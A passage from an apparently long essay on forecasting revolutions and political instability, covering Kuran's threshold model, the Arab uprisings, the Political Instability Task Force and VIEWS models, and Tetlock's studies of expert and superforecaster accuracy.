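| Society B | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

In society A, person 1 protests alone, so 10% of the population is protesting. Everyone else will join only if at least 20% already are, so the protest stops there. In society B, person 2 is willing to join at 10%, which raises the total to 20%. That is enough for person 3 to join, then person 4, and so on until 90% are protesting and only person 10 stays home.

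The societies differ in one person's threshold, and the average threshold is 47% in A and 46% in B. A society with a lower average can even have a smaller protest. If person 1 had a threshold of 0 and the other nine had thresholds of 20%, the average would be only 18%, yet the protest would stop at 10%. A country full of people nearly ready to revolt may therefore stay quiet while a more contented one has a revolution.

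A forecaster can't use general theory to work out which society is which, because people in A and B follow the same rule. Ordinary fieldwork doesn't help much either. Before the protest, a visitor to either society would meet one open dissident and nine people who keep quiet. Person 2 has good reason to lie to a stranger, and may not know what he or she would do in a situation that has never arisen. In East Germany, a researcher would also have had to find the right people to ask among about 16 million.

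The growth of protest in Leipzig, East Germany, fits this pattern. Attendance at the Monday peace prayers in a church there had reached 600 by February 1988, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Before the Fall*. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people demonstrated in the city. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, a study of the East German protests, emphasizes that no group organized the demonstration and that the government did not try to crush it.

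But the theory fits countries without revolutions equally well, since anyone can say that the thresholds there were too high. That explanation is empty until somebody measures the thresholds. Green and Shapiro made the same objection to explaining voting by the satisfaction people get from it. Macy and Evtushenko list studies that have used related models to explain events as different as audience booing, crime sprees and failed share offerings.

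In *Revolutions have succeeded more often in our time*, Beissinger (2022) calls Kuran's work an extreme version of the view that revolutions always come as a surprise. He also criticizes the opposite view, that once the right social conditions exist, some trigger will eventually start a revolution. He found many cases in which the conditions and possible triggers were present but no revolution followed.

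### The Arab uprisings

On 17 December 2010 a Tunisian fruit seller set himself on fire. President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali fled the country four weeks later, and President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt resigned on 11 February 2011.

The latest theory hadn't ruled this out. In August 2010 the American Political Science Review had published *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, by another Bueno de Mesquita, Ethan. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* models revolutionaries who use violence to persuade the public that many others oppose the government. The model has several equilibria, including one in which a revolution may happen and another in which it is certain not to.

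 A Tunisia specialist who read the article that autumn would still have had to find out which equilibrium Tunisia was in.

Middle East specialists had mostly expected Arab governments to last. Gregory Gause, an American expert on Arab politics, argued in 2005 that the United States should not push for democracy in the Arab world, partly because its authoritarian allies there were likely to remain stable. In 2011 he wrote in *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring*, an article in Foreign Affairs, that he had been "spectacularly wrong".

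Gause also noted what the specialists got right. They knew that Arab governments were deeply unpopular and faced serious economic and demographic problems. They rejected the old claim that Islam or Arab culture is hostile to democracy, and knew that Arabs voted in large numbers when elections offered a real choice. They understood that rulers had survived by buying off opponents and crushing revolts, not because people accepted them. Their theory that oil money protects a government also held up fairly well, since Libya was the only one of seven major Arab oil exporters to face a serious challenge in the first months.

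Gause identified three mistakes that specialists had made. They assumed that armies would never abandon their rulers, and had largely stopped studying armies because there had been no successful coups for so long. They thought that economic reform would win governments new supporters, but in Egypt and Tunisia it enriched the presidents' relatives and friends and angered other citizens. They believed that Arabs no longer identified strongly with one another across borders, yet Arabs who had not imitated Iran's protests in 2009 took to the streets within weeks of Tunisia's.

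The error about armies was the most serious, and Gause proposed a rule to correct it. Armies sided with the protesters where they were fairly professional and the population was mostly of one sect, as in Egypt and Tunisia. They split where the ruler's relatives commanded key units, as in Libya and Yemen, and stayed loyal where a minority governed and filled the officer corps, as in Bahrain. It is easy to fit a rule to so few countries afterwards, but Gause named Syria as a test. He wrote that Bashar al-Assad would probably keep power if minority officers remained loyal. Enough of them did for Assad to survive until December 2024, when a rebel offensive drove him out in less than two weeks.

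Some of Gause's colleagues thought he was too hard on the field. Good Authority's *Explaining the Arab uprisings* points out that the field had produced much work on popular mobilization and street politics. *Unrest in the Arab World* concedes that nobody predicted the uprisings, but notes that many scholars correctly doubted that Syria and Libya would replace their leaders as smoothly as Tunisia and Egypt had. That judgment required knowing how these states differed. The specialists were therefore better at predicting what would follow an uprising in a given country than whether one would occur.

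Asking why governments last also seems to have narrowed what researchers looked for. According to Middle East Forum's *The Suddenly New Study of Egypt*, research on Egypt had become "a study of stasis". *Explaining the Unexpected*, which compares the surprises of 1989 and 2011, finds a similar preoccupation among experts on the communist bloc, who tended to see it either as an exceptional totalitarian system or as one gradually becoming more like the West.

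### Two forecasts of Soviet decline

At least two scholars predicted the decline of the Soviet Union years ahead, one from a theory of the underlying process and the other from an observed regularity. Understanding Society's *Large predictions in history* (2013) distinguishes these two kinds of prediction.

The American sociologist Randall Collins used a theory to predict that the Soviet Union would collapse because its empire was overextended. He wrote the essay around 1980 and published it in a 1986 book, as the sociologist Stephen Sanderson recalled in a 1995 message headed "re: collapse". Collins expected the decline to take decades and did not name a year.

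The theory applies to any empire. The blogger Ian Welsh summarizes two of its principles. States with more people and resources than their rivals, counting those of their allies, tend to expand, and so do states at the edge of the map, which have fewer sides to defend. By Collins's time, the Soviet Union had neither advantage, since it had fewer resources than the West and its allies and had long borders to guard, especially after China became hostile. Collins argues that this kind of military burden strains a state's finances until the state breaks down from the top, according to the publisher's description of his *Macrohistory*.

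Collins's forecast is one of the best examples of successful reasoning from general theory, because it needed only a few public facts about the Soviet Union. It also avoided the problem of hidden opinions, since a government can't easily conceal the length of its borders or the number of its enemies.

But one correct forecast is weak evidence for a theory. Sanderson thought it might have been luck and was not convinced that Collins had the right explanation. *Macrohistory: criticism of the sociology in the long run* objects that the Soviet economy was stagnating and the army decaying before the obvious failures in foreign policy. If so, the collapse may have had domestic causes that the theory leaves out. People can also have a suitable theory and fail to use it. In *On collapse of USSR*, Hall remembers Collins arguing that world-systems theory, which explains countries by their place in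 the global economy, should have led to the same prediction. Collins thought too many of its supporters missed it because they were fond of the left.

In *La Chute finale* (1976), the French historian and demographer Emmanuel Todd forecast that the Soviet system would crumble or collapse in ten, twenty or thirty years. One of his main clues was that Soviet infant mortality broke a regularity. The rate was falling steadily in most industrial countries, but in the Soviet Union it rose from about 23 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to about 28 in 1974, after which the government stopped publishing the figure. Todd took this as a sign that the system was failing at basic tasks, whatever production figures the government reported. Demographers later disputed how much of the rise was real, because officials in Soviet Central Asia had become better at recording deaths.

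Todd combined a general idea, that infant mortality reflects how well a society works, with local data that few others had taken seriously. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, 15 years after the book came out and well within the time range he had predicted.

Both forecasts were much better on whether the Soviet Union would decline than on when. Someone who fully believed Todd and spread the probability evenly from 1986 to 2006 would have given any particular year about 5%. A reader in the summer of 1989 could not have learned from either forecast whether the government in Prague would last until Christmas. Both forecasts are compatible with Kuran's theory, though. An overstretched Soviet Union was less likely to send tanks to save its allies, and as people in Leipzig and Prague came to believe it wouldn't, protest became less dangerous and their thresholds fell.

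### Whether surveys could have given warning

*Now out of Never* concludes that revolutions "will inevitably continue to catch the world by surprise". The events of 2011 fit this prediction. But if the problem is that people hide their views, surveying them anonymously or reading their private messages might solve it.

Such surveys existed before 1989. In 1983 Henry Hart published results on how people in five East European countries would vote in free elections, and few favored the communists. A youth research institute in Leipzig found that the share of apprentices who identified strongly with the East German state fell from about half in 1985 to less than a fifth in late 1988. The Czechoslovak government also polled its citizens, but its bulletin warned researchers not to share the results even with their "friends and acquaintances".

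An outsider who saw all these results would have had good reason to think the governments were weak. But the results measured opinions, not thresholds, and people with the same opinion can have very different thresholds, as the formula above shows. Today's methods have the same limitation. In a list experiment, for example, half of the respondents see three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the president". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.2 and 1.8, about 60% support the president, but no individual has had to say whether they do. The researcher learns the average opinion of the group but not the order in which people would join a protest.

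Asking about thresholds directly would be better, but small errors can ruin the result. Suppose that thresholds in a large population follow a bell curve with an average of 25%, and that people with thresholds of zero or below protest whatever others do. If the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, is 12 points, the protest stops growing at about 4% of the population. If it is 13 points, practically everyone joins. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described such jumps in 1978. Now suppose that a survey in the calmer country gets the average right, but individual answers contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The answers then have a standard deviation of √(12² + 5²) = 13, and the calm country looks like one on the verge of revolution. Pollsters could correct for this only if they knew the size of the errors almost exactly.

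People's thresholds can also change. *Eliciting Thresholds for Interdependent Behavior* describes a way to measure them using incentives, which the researchers tried with more than 5,000 American adults in a study of support for affirmative action. After federal support for the policy changed, people's thresholds shifted, although their beliefs and the benefits they saw in affirmative action did not. Thresholds can therefore be measured, at least where people can safely answer honestly, but the results may soon be out of date.

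Publishing a survey could set off a protest, because people who learn that most of their neighbors share their views will expect more of them to join. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* presents a computer model of Kuran's theory, built to explore how much citizens' knowledge of the state of the whole system matters. A government that understands this risk will keep its polls secret, as Czechoslovakia did, so outside forecasters won't see them.

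Governments that read private messages have not reliably foreseen revolutions either. The East German secret police, the Stasi, opened letters, tapped telephones and had well over 100,000 informers. On 31 August 1989 its minister, Erich Mielke, asked senior officers whether an uprising like that of 1953 was about to break out. A colonel replied that it would not, because they were there to prevent it. The Berlin Wall opened ten weeks later. Software can now read far more messages than the Stasi could, but a person who has never considered joining a protest won't have written to anyone about joining one.

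Social media may also change what forecasters are trying to measure. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, describes a popular account of the 2011 uprisings in which easier communication weakens states that had depended on people hiding their views. Even if this account is right and such states are now more fragile, it doesn't follow that anyone can tell which will fall next. Kuran and Romero (2019), in *The Logic of Revolutions*, still call revolutions "typically unforeseeable" because researchers can't observe what determines whether individuals join.

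The claim that revolutions typically come as a surprise is easier to defend than the claim that they inevitably do, because the first revolution in a region makes the next ones less surprising. Garton Ash joked in Prague that the change had taken ten years in Poland, ten months in Hungary and ten weeks in East Germany, and might take ten days in Czechoslovakia. By mid-November 1989, a forecaster who had missed the earlier revolutions could have seen that the Czechoslovak government was in danger. *Overcoming collective action problems in Egypt* (Farrell, 2011) describes how a group of organizers in Cairo decided in early January 2011 to try to repeat what the Tunisians were doing. Anyone who knew of their plans had reason to think a large protest more likely, but the police had contained such protests for years, and the kings of Jordan and Morocco stayed in power through the same upheaval.

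## Forecasting state failure from a few national statistics

Forecasters may be able to tell which countries are at risk even if they can't predict when people will revolt. Since the 1990s, the CIA has funded a group of academics, the Political Instability Task Force, to try to do this. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presents the group's best-known model, which uses only four facts about each country. Although Robert Bates had earlier wanted to merge rational choice with area studies, the model doesn't use game theory or represent people as rational actors.

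### How the Task Force chose its variables

The researchers counted three kinds of instability: civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths, mass killings of an ethnic or political group, and "adverse regime changes", such as a coup against an elected government or the collapse of a state. They did not count peaceful moves to democracy, so the model was not meant to predict what happened in Prague in 1989. Between 1955 and 2003 they found 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years (one country in one year), so instability began in 1.9% of them.

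To study such rare events, they borrowed a method from medicine, where researchers compare patients who have an uncommon disease with similar people who don't. They had usable data on 117 onsets of instability, and matched each with three stable countries from the same region and year. If instability began in an African country in 1969, for example, they randomly picked three African countries that had been stable from at least 1965 to 1971, and compared conditions in all four in 1967.

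They then tried dozens of variables and kept those that helped to distinguish the countries about to become unstable from the others. Four survived:

- Regime type. The most dangerous type was a partial democracy with factionalism, where leaders win office in competitive elections but rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. Thailand before its 2006 coup is an example. The odds of instability were about 37 times those of a full autocracy, other things being equal.
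- Infant mortality. The odds were nearly seven times higher for a country at the 75th percentile than for one at the 25th.
- Conflict in neighboring states. Having at least four neighbors with armed conflicts multiplied the odds by 22.
- State-led discrimination against a minority, which roughly doubled them.

Some of these figures are very uncertain; the 95% confidence interval for the effect of neighbors, for example, runs from 3 to 142. Economic growth, inflation, inequality, ethnic diversity, oil exports and the share of young people in the population were among the variables that added nothing. The researchers had expected to need complicated models, and different ones for wars and coups, but more complex methods did not do substantially better.

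Using data from two years earlier, the model correctly classified 80.3% of the onsets and 81.8% of the stable cases. In a test on sub-Saharan Africa alone, its accuracy averaged 85%.

Goldstone and colleagues chose these four variables by how well they predicted state failure, rather than deducing them from a theory of behavior. They did start from the idea that a united government can defeat almost any rebellion, so that states fail when their elites are divided, and the result for factionalism fits this. But most of the variables that theorists had proposed failed as predictors. Infant deaths do not directly cause coups, and the infant mortality rate probably reflects many other things, such as poverty and bad government, as it did when Emmanuel Todd used it to forecast the decline of the Soviet Union.

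The same four variables work on several continents, which is good evidence that an outsider can learn something useful about a country without studying it closely. The model is much weaker evidence that political situations can be deduced from first principles, because the researchers needed half a century of records to find the pattern. The data also required some local knowledge, such as judgments about whether each country's politics were factional. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that these judgments partly reflected low-level violence, so the model might be using existing violence to predict later violence. Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of unrest to check this, and the effect of regime type hardly changed.

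### Why most alarms are false

An accuracy of 80% sounds as if four out of five warnings should come true. In fact, fewer than one in ten would. Take 1,000 country-years in which instability begins in 2%, or 20. A model that is right about 80% of both groups raises an alarm for 16 of the 20. It also raises a false alarm for 20% of the other 980, which is 196. The share of alarms that are correct is therefore

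16 / (16 + 196) = 7.5%.

A forecaster who always predicted stability would be right in 98% of cases, more often than the model, but would never give a warning.

The Brier score also barely improves. Always forecasting the base rate of 2% gives an expected score of 0.0196. Forecasting 7.5% after an alarm and 0.5% otherwise gives about 0.0188. Countries with an alarm have 15 times the risk of the rest, but instability is still unlikely in any one of them.

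Goldstone and colleagues obtained almost the same result with real data. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they ranked every eligible country by its estimated risk, using only earlier data to set the weights. If the riskiest fifth count as alarms, the results are:

| | Instability began | Stayed stable | Share with instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 233 | 7.2% |
| No alarm | 3 | 992 | 0.3% |

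The researchers had chosen the four variables after looking at data through 2003, so this was not quite a true forecast. A later reassessment, *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's predictive power varied substantially over time and peaked in this test period. The table may therefore show the model at its best.

Even so, the ranking would have been useful. A foreign ministry that closely watched only the riskiest fifth of these countries would have been watching 18 of the 21 where instability began. Fourteen of the 21 were in the riskiest tenth, where the chance of an onset was about 11% a year. If that risk stays constant, the chance over five years is about 45%, close to the researchers' estimate that almost half of the countries entering this group become unstable within five years.

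The model is much less informative about timing. Its accuracy fell only to about 75% when it used data from four years before the event instead of two. It mostly measures lasting conditions, which put a country at risk for years without showing in which year the event will happen. Its score also doesn't show who will be involved or what the trigger will be. A country would get the same score whether a colonel was planning a coup or a minority was arming itself, and an assassination wouldn't immediately change the score.

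Decision-makers also can't assume that improving a statistic in the model would reduce the risk. A vaccination campaign that lowered infant mortality would lower the model's estimate, but a coup might be just as likely as before. Goldstone and colleagues hoped that reforming political institutions would help more, but warned that countries moving toward democracy often pass through the intermediate types of regime, including partial democracy with factionalism, the most dangerous type of all.

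### Significant variables that predict poorly

Scholars had already published many statistical studies of civil war. Most reported whether a variable was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a pattern. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) argued in *The perils of policy by p-value* that this research had produced many significant results but little accurate guidance on when conflicts would begin. Governments were getting advice based on significance from people who had seldom checked whether their models could predict conflict.

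An invented example shows how a statistically significant factor can still be a poor predictor. Suppose that half of 7,500 country-years are in mountainous countries, and that civil wars begin in 94 of these and in 56 of the others. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 500 tries, so it is highly significant. But someone who predicted a war in every mountainous country every year would be right only 2.5% of the time, hardly better than the base rate of 2%, and would miss more than a third of the wars. Terrain also doesn't change from year to year, so it can't explain why a war starts this year and not last year.

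Goldstone and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested the variables from an influential 2003 model by James Fearon and David Laitin, which include income, population and mountainous terrain. On the same data, those variables classified about 71% of cases correctly, compared with about 82% for the Task Force's four variables. Several of the Fearon and Laitin variables were not statistically significant for identifying instability two years ahead.

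Testing a model on data that was not used to build it is now standard. *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction* (2013) moved from yearly to monthly forecasts, up to six months ahead, and argued that predictive tests should be one of the main standards for judging models of conflict.

### Monthly forecasts of war deaths

Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run the best-known public system of this kind, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS). It forecasts how many people will die in armed conflict each month for whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares about 55 kilometers wide.

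VIEWS has also organized competitions, in the first of which teams forecast changes in the number of deaths. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) recall in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that most of the models did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. Even sophisticated models tended to miss the outbreak of conflict in places that had been peaceful.

In the second competition, 13 teams forecast the probability of different death tolls from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. They also made test forecasts for 2018 to 2023. The main score extends the Brier score to quantities. If a forecaster names a single number, the score is the distance between that number and the actual death toll, so lower scores are better. Hegre and colleagues published the scores of four simple forecasts for comparison.

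| Forecast for each country | Average score, 2018–2023 | Score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 56.8 | 53.5 |
| About as many deaths as in the latest month of data | 158.2 | 679.0 |
| The range of its own past 12 months | 49.4 | 50.4 |
| The range of all countries over the past 20 years | 56.2 | 52.7 |

Predicting no deaths anywhere does fairly well because 87% of country-months have none. Forecasting from a country's own past year improves the average score by only 13%, but that average depends heavily on a few large wars, especially those in Ethiopia and Ukraine. On a second measure, which rewards putting probability close to the actual number of deaths, forecasting from the past year does far better than predicting none (0.65 against 1.59; lower is again better).

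The poor score of 679 probably comes mostly from Ethiopia. The data for the 2023 forecasts ended in October 2022, when the war in Tigray was extremely deadly, and the two sides signed a peace agreement on 2 November. Anyone who read the news that week could have greatly improved the forecast. A forecast of no change can therefore be very easy or very hard to beat, depending on the period and the measure.

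In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) describe their entry, which combined many decision trees to forecast deaths in each 55-kilometer square up to a year ahead. With few exceptions, their models beat the simple forecasts on the test years, but by small margins, since more than 99% of the monthly figures are zero. Simulations suggested that these margins reflect sizable improvements in the places where people are fighting. The researchers add that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will start there.

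### Whether local events add to national statistics

Records of recent violence improve these forecasts far more than anything else. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reprints VIEWS results from 2019 that show this for individual map squares. The measure is average precision, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser alarm thresholds. A bare model scored 0.049. Adding conflict history raised this to 0.225, and adding every other type of data raised it only to 0.245.

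Later models need even less information about a country. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes a model that uses only the pattern of past violence, without political or economic indicators. It had higher average precision than the 2020 version of VIEWS. In *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* (2025), Thomas Chadefaux and Thomas Schincariol found that models using only recent conflict matched or beat complex ones, and that adding slow-changing national conditions often made forecasts worse.

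Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The role of theory in conflict prediction*, used richer local data to forecast violence between communities in West Africa, such as clashes between farmers and herders. One set of variables covered the environment, including rainfall and lost farmland. Another covered government, including surveys of trust in traditional leaders, which a field researcher might also ask about. Each set improved the forecasts for 2020 when the model had no data on past violence, but neither made any real difference once that data was added. This is probably because drought and distrust had already affected the recorded violence.

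These results are compatible with the Task Force's success with national statistics because the two projects addressed different problems. VIEWS includes ongoing wars, and much of its accuracy comes from recognizing that they usually continue. The Task Force could not use this clue, the best in the VIEWS data, because it left out countries where a conflict was already under way. VIEWS also has to distinguish one month from the next, and a country's infant mortality barely changes in a month. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which tests another pattern-based model against VIEWS, uses a six-month horizon because a year is probably too far ahead for reliable forecasts of this kind.

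Forecasters can't use past violence to predict war in a country that has been peaceful. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller 2021) tries to solve this problem by using software to extract topics from millions of newspaper articles. The topics gave useful forecasts even for previously peaceful countries, so news can add information where event records and national statistics are both weak predictors. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) argues that text about the actors is also needed to predict when an existing conflict will escalate, because models that extend past patterns predict escalation poorly.

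Theory may help forecasters decide which events to count. Blair and Sambanis (2020), in *Forecasting Civil Wars*, built a small model from theories of how disputes escalate and supplied it with recent event data. They reported that it predicted civil wars better than models that searched the data without a theory and models based on national characteristics. Andreas Beger and two colleagues replied in 2021 that this advantage depended on an unusual way of smoothing the accuracy curves, and that several of the rival models did better without it. Blair and Sambanis disputed the criticism. Either way, their model could not forecast from theory alone, because it needed a record of what governments and their opponents had recently done to one another.

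The British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts for internal planning, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a progress report to a funder. But the governments rarely tell the researchers how they use the forecasts, so it is hard to know whether any decisions have changed as a result. Mittermaier and Gottwick recommend that such forecasts be treated as risk assessments and that people who can judge the situation check each warning.

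## Specialists, generalists and role-players in forecasting tests

Having a country expert check a statistical warning makes sense only if such experts forecast the country's future better than other people do. In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock began to doubt that they do. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that Tetlock had noticed highly respected analysts disagreeing about how the Cold War was going and what would come next. Tetlock therefore collected forecasts that could be proved wrong and waited to see how they turned out.

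### Two decades of expert forecasts

Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, including journalists, economists and intelligence analysts. They predicted, for example, whether apartheid would end peacefully in South Africa and whether Quebec would secede from Canada. Quillette's *Inside the Superforecasters* (2015) reports 82,000 predictions between 1983 and 2003, while *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), by Tetlock and colleagues, reports about 29,000. The larger figure probably counts the probability assigned to each answer separately, since a typical question had three possible answers.

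The blogger Jason Collins describes the format of Tetlock's forecasting test in *Expert Political judgment*. Participants rated each of three outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. For economic growth, the outcomes might be less than 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and more than 3.25%. An expert who rated them 2, 7 and 1 was giving a 70% chance of growth in the middle range. Tetlock then measured calibration and discrimination. Forecasters have good calibration if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They have good discrimination if they give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Someone who always answers with the base rate has excellent calibration but no discrimination.

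In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock compared specialists' forecasts in their own field with those of experts from other fields, such as a Latin America scholar answering questions about the Soviet Union. The specialists were hardly more accurate. Both groups clearly beat Berkeley undergraduates who had read only a short briefing. But the experts had trouble beating simple rules, such as assuming that each outcome would occur as often as in the past or that a recent trend would continue. Statistical models did better still. Jason Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concludes that experts forecast poorly, though better than non-experts.

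In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) stand by the findings that specialists struggled to beat outsiders and had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader or policy and on economic indicators. They reject the broader claim, reported by many journalists, that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, and complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did.

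Knowledge of a country therefore seems to bring forecasters sharply diminishing returns. The students' briefing was not enough, but years of specialized study added little to what a well-read outsider knew. The specialists may instead have known more than the outsiders but used their knowledge badly. Nobody in the study forecast from theory alone, so it doesn't show how much worse that would have been.

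### One big idea or many small ones

Tetlock found signs of such misuse when he used a questionnaire to sort the experts by how they thought. He called the two groups hedgehogs and foxes, after a fable that a Slate Star Codex review of his later work sums up as "the fox knows many things, the hedgehog knows one big thing." Hedgehogs tried to explain as much as possible with a single theory and were confident in it. Foxes combined several, often conflicting, ideas and changed their minds more readily. The foxes were more accurate, and whether an expert was left-wing or right-wing mattered much less.

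A theory can be informative and still produce useless forecasts if its owner trusts it too much. Suppose an expert's theory picks the right side of yes-or-no questions 70% of the time. If she announces 90% for whichever side it favors, her expected Brier score is

0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25,

the same as for always saying 50%. A colleague who picks sides equally well but announces 70% gets 0.21. However, caution doesn't explain the whole difference. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the foxes also had better discrimination, so they didn't win just by staying close to the middle.

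The hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own field, probably because someone who knows many facts about a country can always find some that fit a favorite theory. Belgium's history could have given plenty of support to an expert who believed that its parties always compromise at the last moment, or to one who believed that its language groups must eventually separate. Tetlock's result is therefore evidence against both deducing everything from one theory and assuming that deep knowledge of one place will correct the theory's mistakes.

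The hedgehogs' poor record counts less heavily against formal theory, because they mostly reasoned in words and could choose which facts to consider. Bueno de Mesquita also relies on a single theory, but his procedure makes analysts rate every actor before they see what the model predicts. Hedgehogs are also occasionally right when almost everyone else is wrong, as Randall Collins was about the Soviet Union. An average over thousands of questions gives little weight to one such success, however important it is.

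### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, held a forecasting tournament. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers, few of whom were specialists in the countries concerned. Each year they put the most accurate 2% into small teams and called them superforecasters. Most stayed well ahead of the other volunteers in later years, so their success was not just luck.

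The superforecasters were generalists, but they used local data. They could look up anything and revise their forecasts every day, and those who made frequent small revisions tended to be the most accurate. Tetlock and Gardner recommend starting with a base rate, such as how often Belgian governments fall early, and then adjusting it to the case. One superforecaster had to estimate whether laboratories would find signs of polonium poisoning in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. He began by finding out how fast polonium decays and whether a test could still detect it years later.

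This part of the work has changed little now that AI agents forecast about as well as the best humans. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an agent that read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board for one question, and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels. A country specialist might already have known where to look, but a generalist who is willing to search can find many of the same facts and may be better at turning them into a probability.

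According to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, the project's best method of combining many people's forecasts beat American intelligence analysts with access to secret information by about 30%. Many accounts wrongly credit this result to superforecasters as such. The analysts had made their forecasts through an internal prediction market with little trading, and a similar market for the project's volunteers did about as well. On this evidence, generalists using public sources roughly matched analysts with secret ones, and much of the 30% advantage came from how the forecasts were combined.

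Even the best forecasters are far from perfect. Harford reports that the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on a newer set of questions, on an index where always saying 50% earns 50 and being certain and right every time earns 100. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all happened would get the same score, and a Brier score of about 0.10.

### Which questions, and how far ahead

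Specialists can reasonably object to the choice of questions. The IARPA organizers picked ones with sensible answers between 10% and 90%. This excluded the kind of easy question that Tetlock suspected in Bueno de Mesquita's record, but also most great surprises. In the autumn of 2010, few people would have given Tunisia's president even a 10% chance of losing power within months, so a question about it would probably not have qualified. We can therefore learn little from the tournament about who is best at noticing that a revolution is possible.

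A tournament question also needs a clear answer by a fixed date, but much of what specialists know doesn't take that form. They may know why an army is loyal or which concession would satisfy a party. De Neufville makes the related complaint that decision makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome. They also need to know why it is likely and what would make it less so.

Defenders of tournaments can answer that everyone faced the same questions, which mattered to the intelligence services. If specialists understand a country better than outsiders do, this should sometimes improve their forecasts of important events there. That is a good reply about forecasting, but it doesn't show that the volunteers could have explained the events as well as the specialists or advised someone on how to change them.

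Another problem is that most of the questions closed within a year, while a specialist's understanding of a country's institutions might improve forecasts only over decades. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked forecasters about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and by 2022 he could score all of these forecasts. He and his colleagues counted people as specialists if they had postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity.

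The forecasting questions covered only things that change slowly, such as which countries have declared and tested nuclear weapons and where national borders run, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the topics where specialists had no short-run advantage. The two topics may differ because a weapons program needs reactors or centrifuges, which take years to build and are hard to hide completely, while a secession may depend more on opinions and opportunities that nobody can observe in advance.

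Some of the skill in a long-range forecast has nothing to do with the region. If the chance of an event is f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

A forecaster who gives a country a 4% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power within five years should give it about an 18% chance over 25 years if the risk stays constant. Similarly, a risk of 1% a year compounds to 63% over a century. People who add up the yearly risks get 100%, and those who average them get 1%. A specialist who makes either mistake can lose the benefit of knowing the country well.

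Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small, the forecasters had little time, and the measure of expertise was crude. The result also depends on how history turned out. If Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, the specialists' advantage would have been larger, and a nuclear war would have eliminated it. The study is still the best reply to the objection about short horizons, and it suggests that specialists do have a long-range advantage on some topics.

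### Game theorists and students playing roles

In all these tests, people could use their own knowledge of the countries involved, but Kesten Green ran experiments in which everyone depended on the same written facts. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) and *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) compared three ways of predicting how real conflicts had ended. Green disguised the conflicts by changing names and other details, and excluded the answers of people who identified the real case.

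One conflict was between Iraq and Syria in 1975. Syria had dammed the Euphrates and begun to fill the reservoir, which reduced the flow of water into Iraq. Both countries moved troops to the border before Saudi Arabia called them to talks. Participants chose from a short list of possible decisions, such as Iraq declaring war, Iraq bombing the dam, or Syria releasing more water.

Some students read the material and picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theory experts did the same. Green emailed 558 of them for the first study, and 21 took part. Other students acted out the conflict. Each received descriptions of the conflict and of one role, along with the list of possible decisions. They could improvise as long as they stayed in character, and most groups had up to about an hour. In a dispute over nurses' pay, two students played managers, two played union negotiators, and a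 fifth played a mediator who stepped in if the others had not agreed within 30 minutes. A group's forecast was the decision it reached, or the one it expected to reach if time ran out.

The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts from both studies, together with some that Green and Scott Armstrong collected separately.

| Conflict | Guessing at random | Students' judgment | Game theorists | Role-players |
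|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seeking state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Pay of American football players | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
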